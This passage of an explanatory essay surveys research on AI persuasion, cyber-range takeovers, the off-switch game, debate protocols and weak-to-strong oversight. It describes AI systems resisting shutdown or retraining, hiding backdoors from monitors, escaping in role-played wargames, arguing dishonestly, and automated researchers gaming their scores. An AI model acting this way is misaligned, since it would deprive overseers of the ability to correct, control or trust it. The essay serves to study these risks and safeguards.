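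| Persuader | Shift compared with control (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics by vote, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier chats. Their improvement afterwards was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers estimated each persuader's results separately, none of the 318 estimates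 was above the AI average.

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Alexander's superintelligence wins people over by understanding their hopes and fears, whereas the AI in these experiments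 mostly gave people more facts, or apparent facts, than a human could type.

A fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

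The effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy chats. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might sustain the effects, but the researchers did not test that.

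The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. An official whose colleagues disagree with the AI might be much harder to persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result counts somewhat against that prediction, but persuading people to donate is very different from persuading a guard to open a door. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, and many donors presumably wanted to help.

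The researchers, not the AI, chose which side it argued, and they told it how to argue. In such cases the influence goes to whoever gives the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could strengthen large companies, political campaigns and states, or the developers who decide which positions a model will argue for. Greater capability would then bring greater power, as the argument for AI rule assumes, but to particular people rather than to the AI. The researchers also say that a system with aims of its own could persuade the people who audit it, which would threaten human control more directly.

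### Breaking into networks

An AI system that can break into computers could gain access to money, information and other machines without anyone's consent. AISI measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

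In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | not completed |
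| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |

Chance could explain the difference between three and six completions, because each count comes from only ten attempts. No model had completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, before May.

Skilled people can already do what these models did, so the results are not evidence of superhuman ability. AI's advantage here is again mainly in numbers, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once, while few experts have 20 hours to spare. The simulated networks were also small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. A company with an alert security team would be harder to take over, but AISI's results do not show how much harder.

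## Could people direct a system whose reasoning they cannot follow?

People can direct experts whose reasoning they can't follow, as the officials who ran the Manhattan Project did. This works best when the experts' aims are acceptable, the people directing them can end the arrangement, and somebody can check the work. Philosophers and computer scientists have examined whether these conditions could hold for an AI far more capable than any person.

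### Do better aims come with intelligence?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that good conduct need not come with intelligence, whereas Son assumed in his 2025 letter that it does. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and becoming a better planner would not by itself change its goal.

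The main objection is that a being intelligent enough would discover what is morally right and then want to do it. Bostrom answers that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

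This reply depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Someone who counts moral understanding as part of intelligence can reject the thesis, but a system that was brilliant at planning and had no moral understanding would be just as powerful under either definition.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Neither version gives the probability that a developer will build such an agent. Developers don't pick goals at random. They train today's models on human writing and reward them for being helpful. So the thesis is a good reason not to assume that a very capable system will be benevolent, but it isn't evidence that such a system will be hostile.

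### Why most goals might favour staying switched on

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. These include staying switched on and gaining money, energy and computing power. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's summary of the problem, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%.

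An AI can have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programs it to value its own survival, as the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro pointed out in 2008. Some people object that software, unlike people, has not evolved to fear death, but the coffee robot doesn't need that fear. Resisting raises its chance of fetching the coffee from 95% to 100%.

A better objection is that the argument assumes a system that plans in the real world and gives little weight to anything besides its goal. Stockfish does nothing to stop anyone from closing it, because it plans only chess moves. A system with ten minutes to finish a task would gain little from acquiring a power station. And if training made the coffee robot treat disabling its switch as being as bad as a ten-point drop in its chance of success, it would leave the switch alone. Instrumental convergence is therefore a tendency that developers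 can counteract. It should matter more for agents that pursue a goal for weeks than for a program that answers one question.

Bostrom thinks software may have more reason to keep its final goal than to survive. A system whose goal is to count sand has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because it would then count less sand. It may have little reason to protect a particular copy of itself if other copies share the goal. Such a system might accept the shutdown of one machine but resist retraining, and that resistance would undermine people's ability to set its aims. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

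### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot has an action in mind and moves first, with three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait.
- It can switch itself off.

If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only goal is to produce as much value as possible for the human, but it isn't sure how much the action is worth to her. If the robot is off, the value to her is 0.

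Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The expected value of acting at once is:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. But suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

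0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10 = 6 − 10*p*

This is more than 2 only when *p* is below 0.4, so a robot that wants exactly what the human wants will defer to her if she is wrong 30% of the time, but not if she is wrong half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot waits because the human's decision gives it information about what she wants. If it treated her pressing the switch as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting.

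### What a wider gap in judgement does

In the example, 40% is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only if the human errs less often than it would.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | The robot waits if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*p* | 40% |
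| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*p* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*p* | 1% |

A system that gets better at predicting what people want thus has less reason to ask them. People are also likely to make more mistakes as its plans get harder to understand. If they can't follow a plan at all, their decision is little better than a coin toss, and waiting in the first example is worth only 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. The car serves the toddler well, but the toddler is not in charge, like the baby in Hinton's example. If AI systems came to judge people's interests much better than people do, even a perfectly well-meaning system could have a reason to treat adults the same way.

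People's mistakes may not be spread evenly. In one version of the game, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, so her mistakes do less harm than a single error rate suggests. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics, so *p* alone is rarely enough to predict it.

A system has more reason to defer to a person when the possible loss is larger. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that an action is worth +10. If the action would otherwise be worth −10, the system defers only to a person who is wrong less than once in 1,000 decisions. If it would otherwise be worth −1,000, acting at once has an expected value of 8.99, and waiting for a person who is wrong with probability *p* has an expected value of 9.99 − 10.99*p*, so the system defers to anyone who is wrong less than about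 9% of the time. Even a system with much better judgement than people therefore has a reason to ask before doing something that could be catastrophic, provided it still gives catastrophe some probability.

Developers could also make a system less certain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the system more reason to wait but makes it less useful, because it misjudges which actions are worth proposing. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, and a highly capable system would have many.

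A more serious limitation is that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If it had another way to learn them, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. A related difficulty, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference, is that a system that has already learned everything it can from people gains no new information from their objections. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the players may not see everything that matters, which is closer to the position of people who can't follow a system's reasoning.

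In the original game, the robot can also disable its switch without penalty. In the last row of the table, where the person errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.4 to the robot and acting at once is worth only 0.4 more. The robot would therefore wait if disabling the switch carried a penalty above 0.4. Putting the switch on separate hardware with a guard might create such a penalty, though a far more capable system might find an easy way around both.

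These calculations assume that the system's goal is to give people what they want. A system with a different goal has no such reason to wait, so the switch has to work even if the system has no incentive to leave it alone.

### When checking is easier than doing

Better methods of checking would help the human make fewer errors, which would give the system more reason to defer to her. They would also help people supervise a system with bad aims.

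Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid by confirming that each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Mathematicians may search for a proof for years, but if they write it in a formal language, a simple computer program can check every step. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the answer.

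Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

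Much important work is hard to check as well as hard to do. If a company follows an AI's advice to enter a new market, it never sees what would have happened otherwise. A government that reforms its pension system may wait 30 years for the results. People can agree on all the consequences of a law and still disagree about whether it is fair, and no test can settle that disagreement.

Hidden flaws cause trouble even where there are good tests. One failing input is enough to prove that a program has a bug, but proving that it has none requires covering every possible input. A capable system trying to sabotage a program would need only one flaw that nobody thought to look for.

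### Letting two AI systems argue

A second AI system could look for the flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable system. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

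"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, recommend holidays in Alaska and Bali respectively. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate narrows to one disputed point, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places. The proposal relies on the claim that in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

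Irving and colleagues show how much debate could achieve in theory. A judge limited to polynomial time can answer questions in P without help, and questions in NP if an AI proposes answers for the judge to check. With two debaters who play perfectly and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

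Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody could check them one by one, so Alice must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half of the range in the same way. After about 333 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge can quickly test whether it is prime. If Alice's first total was false and Bob picked a false figure every time, she loses.

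The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". They worry that people may accept a falsehood because they already believe it, or that a good argument may need concepts the judge doesn't have. Each debate also follows a single line of argument, which suits a question about prime numbers better than one that depends on many pieces of weak evidence. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were persuasive, but the AI had no opponent to expose them. Trials with real judges are needed to find out whether an opponent helps enough.

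### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes worked on tests of debate with human judges and debaters. *Debate Update*, a post from December 2020, reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The team had no fix for these obfuscated arguments.

Testing for primes is an example. A fast test can show that a very large product of two primes isn't prime, but no fast method is known for finding its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. She divides all the possible factors into four ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can work out that at least one of the four claims is false, but neither can tell which, and the honest debater loses if he challenges a true one.

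In this case the judge could run the fast test herself, but she would have no such test for a 1,000-page argument that a new reactor design is safe. The honest debater might have good evidence that the conclusion was wrong and still be unable to point to the mistake.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that an honest debater can carry out an exponential number of steps. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest debater who can use exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out in full an argument that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

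*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer protocol in which the two debaters, a prover and an estimator, have different jobs. The prover breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a small question that human judgement settles. The prover earns more the further off the estimator's probability was in the direction she named.

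This removes most of the reward for obfuscation. Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover can only guess, so she will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about 6 points, so she gains little.

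Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win if she has a suitable way to break up her argument and can answer every subclaim correctly. They also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

"Suitable" means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the prover claims that most studies support it. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the claim is wrong is at most about 4%. An argument that fails if any of its 100 steps is wrong is much more fragile, because a 1% chance of error at each step could make failure certain if the errors never coincided. If the prover can't find a robust way to argue for a true claim, the protocol rejects it. That is safer than accepting a false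 claim, but people may lose some correct and useful answers.

Another limit is the number of subclaims. Going from 4 subclaims at a time to 10 multiplies the proof's bound on the estimator's computation by about 650,000. The result is also new, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover, which has to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. This approach, the debate protocols and ordinary proofs all show that people could sometimes check conclusions they could never have reached themselves. But they all need a question that can eventually be reduced to something the judge can get right, which may not be possible for a question such as whether a country should sign a treaty.

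### Is containment mathematically impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) claims that no method can guarantee that a superintelligence will do no harm. Its argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

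The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program and any input for it.
2. Write a new program that first runs the old one on that input and then, if the old one stops, harms people.
3. The new program does harm only if the old one stops, so a perfect harm-checker could be used to find out whether any program stops.
4. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is much stronger than the theorem supports. The paper allows for approximate checkers with a very small error rate. It also points out that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear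 war.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but it allows one that answers "safe", "harmful" or "don't know". People could then run only the programs that the checker labels safe. It would turn away some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one. Programmers can also write software that is easy to check. For example, if every loop in a program has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, and each step takes a limited time, the program is certain to stop.

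*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the same distinction between all programs and a particular one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. It argues that developers could still build provably aligned systems by combining operations already proved to be aligned, and that such systems should always stop after a finite number of steps.

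Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, arguing that restricted programs could never tackle problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, so a superintelligence could not be a restricted program. CSER answers that these problems are not arbitrary, and that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. CSER is right about the logic, because solving hard problems is not the same as being able to run every program. But nobody has shown that a system built under such restrictions could match the abilities of one built without them.

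One of the paper's examples now counts against its argument. To show how unpredictable even tiny programs can be, Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 very simple machines that researchers believed, but could not prove, would run forever. The general problem of whether a program will ever stop is undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration proved whether each remaining machine of that size would stop and had a computer check the proof.

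Recent papers keep the theoretical limit but state it more narrowly. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, and notes that the theorem concerns a machine's behaviour over all inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, and concludes only that a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions is unlikely. It also cites a result that matters more for neural networks, which are finite. Checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard even for networks without loops, so there is probably no method that does this quickly in every case, although a particular network may still be practical to check.

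*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. That may be true, but full control is a higher standard than being in charge. A government can direct an army without being able to predict or prevent every crime its soldiers commit. But if a system could do irreversible damage, even a small error rate might be too high.

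The practical obstacles are larger than the one the theorem poses. Developers train today's AI models rather than assembling them from proven parts, and no programmer chose the models' billions of numerical settings one by one. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers can define what it means for two trains to be on the same stretch of track, but nobody has written an equally exact definition of harming people. Engineers may have more success with narrower guarantees, for example that a program can't send data outside the computer it runs on. People could check a proof of that without following any of the system's other reasoning.

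## What do experiments show about weaker overseers of stronger systems?

Nobody can yet test oversight on an AI far more capable than every person, so researchers study smaller versions of the problem. They have a weak model supervise a stronger one, or ask a judge to settle a question that better-informed AI systems are arguing about. They mostly use questions with known answers so they can tell how often the overseer is right.

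### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what a strong model learns from a teacher that makes mistakes. The team, at OpenAI, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best result it could reach. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

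PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (best result − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 50%. If the student copied all its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, the PGR would be 0%.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

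| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 language tests | about 50% when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 |
| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate the task. They also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher. For the widest gap between teacher and student on the language tests, this raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method works only if the student is right when it disagrees. If a system had learned a bad goal, rewarding its confidence would not correct that.

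The lowest result, for predicting human preferences, matters most for control because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well. Burns and colleagues concluded that such training will probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques.

A wider gap made supervision worse in some tests but not in others. In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, and *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that this share fell steadily as the gap widened in an image test. On the language tests, however, larger students recovered more of the gap.

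The experiment was also easier than supervising a superhuman system would be. GPT-4's pretraining data included examples of people doing such tasks well, but nobody could provide examples of superhuman work. A superhuman model might be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating the errors of a small model.

More recent work has tried to explain and improve these results. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that a student can improve on imperfect labels if pretraining has already brought it close enough to the right solution. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that predicts which of the teacher's labels are correct and relies on those. Each student can then teach the next, and the gains build up.

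### Debates with a less informed judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested Irving and colleagues' debate proposal with questions about science-fiction stories. The judge could not read the story, but the two AI debaters could. Each argued for one of two answers over three rounds, and a tool checked whether their quotations came from the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

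| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the idea that an opponent helps expose falsehoods. But the judges lacked information rather than ability, and any of the human judges could have checked the answer by reading the story.

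Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information but different abilities. They used nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges included three weaker models. Debate always led to more accurate judgements than a consultant, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less clear. On the text-only tasks with no hidden information, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse.

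Judges also need to notice when the answer a stronger AI would choose itself is wrong. Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where the AI argued for that answer. Judges caught wrong answers much more often in a debate than with a consultant, but they also rejected right answers somewhat more often in a debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments before human judges without expertise in them. The judges picked one of two statements before the debate and again afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant produced no improvement. In a version with groups of judges, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

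Debate thus corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The five human experiments averaged about 100 judgements each, so chance alone could produce such a score. The human judges in the story experiment did much better, perhaps because they could rely on verified quotations.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues therefore doubt that developers can simply replace human judges with weaker models.

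*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. Debate depends on truth giving a persuader an advantage, and the paper suggests that this advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. The evidence comes from conversations rather than debates.

Some judges may do better when the AI systems cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. An agreed answer may be easier to follow, but the judge no longer has a debater with a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

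### Elo scales for overseers and the systems they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how the chance of successful oversight depends on the size of the gap. They chose 14 language models and had them play four games. In each game a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini", which tries to get past it:

- In Mafia, five Guards discuss which player is secretly working against them, then vote.
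- In Debate, the Guard judges between two Houdinis arguing for opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

The researchers recorded how often each model won as Guard against each model as Houdini. They then estimated two Elo ratings per model for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, choosing the ratings whose gaps best predicted these win rates.

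Next they compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, one of the websites that rate chatbots by users' preferences. They expected the relationship to have three parts. A model too weak to understand a game gains nothing from a small improvement, so its game rating is flat at first. Above some general rating *g*₁, the game rating rises in a straight line:

game rating = lowest rating + α × (*g* − *g*₁)

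Here *g* is the general rating, and α is how many points the game rating rises for each point of *g*. Above a higher threshold, *g*₂, the model plays as well as possible, so its game rating is flat again. Engels and colleagues saw all three parts in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

Not every game shows both flat parts, so they compared four curves: a plain straight line, a line with a flat part at the bottom, one with a flat part at the top, and one with both. They chose the curve with the lowest value of the Akaike information criterion:

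AIC = 2(*k* − ln *L*)

*L* is the probability of the data under the curve, and *k* is the number of values the researchers estimated to draw it. A flat part therefore has to improve the fit enough to justify estimating an extra value.

The table shows how each side's game rating changed with its general rating, and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's. At that gap, Chatbot Arena users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

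| Game | Guard's rating | Houdini's rating | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slowly | rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, at 51.7%. But a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games. The weaker judge therefore contributed almost nothing to debate's success rate.

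In three of the games, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. That would be encouraging if overseers kept pace with the systems they oversee, but it puts a weak Guard at a large disadvantage. In Wargames, for example, a Houdini gains little from being more capable, while a Guard 400 points behind loses much of its skill as a monitor.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The models were following instructions to play a role, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. Engels and colleagues say that the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. More capable Houdinis produced working flaws more often, but the Guards found them about as easily as those from weaker Houdinis.

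*FormalJudge* (2026) provides more evidence that the gap in ability between overseer and system matters. It tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), pairing each as judge with each as the agent it oversaw. Ordinary AI judges were less accurate at detecting deception by larger agents. Judges that used formal verification, which checks claims with strict logical rules, stayed above 90% accuracy whatever the agent's size. This fits the theory that people can oversee a stronger system if they can reduce its work to something easy to check.

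### When a chain of overseers helps

People could also try to cross a wide gap in ability in smaller steps, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Burns and colleagues found that a chain with two intermediate models improved results on chess puzzles, but helped only slightly on language tests and not at all with human preferences.

Engels and colleagues worked out when a chain should help. In the simplest case, each extra point of general ability adds one point to both the Guard's and the Houdini's game rating. If the total gap is *G* points and there are *n* equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is:

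P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))^*n*

*A* is the Guard's lead in game rating over an equally capable Houdini. More steps make each gap smaller but add chances to fail. The next table applies the formula to a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Success if the Guard leads an equal opponent by 400 points | Success if the Guard has no lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
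| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With a 400-point lead, four steps are best. Each succeeds about 76% of the time, so all four succeed about a third of the time. If the Guard has no lead, extra steps lower the chance of success. A chain therefore helps when, between systems of equal ability, overseeing is easier than evading oversight.

The success rates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so adding more intermediate overseers wouldn't raise these low figures. The calculation also treats each step as independent, but a system that wrongly passed one check would oversee the next, and its faults could affect every later step.

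Even a reliable method could eventually fail if developers had to repeat it for every new generation of models. If oversight has a 1% chance of failing in each generation, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% after 69 generations. With a 10% chance, it passes 50% after seven.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can also help improve methods of supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model (4 billion parameters) with a weak teacher (0.5 billion). Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 23%. After five more days, and 800 hours of work in total, the nine copies reached 97%.

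Their best method also worked on mathematics (94%) and less well on coding (47%). It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system. The AI researchers could also submit each idea and receive its PGR, which the scoring system could calculate only because it had the correct answers. People overseeing a superhuman system might have no such score. Some of the AI researchers found ways to get good scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

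Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave similar AI researchers a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. Each team worked on one behaviour for up to 48 hours, training a small model in different ways and testing the results. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

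The agents also did better than 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research. The people proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, but none of the methods they reported came from those attempts.

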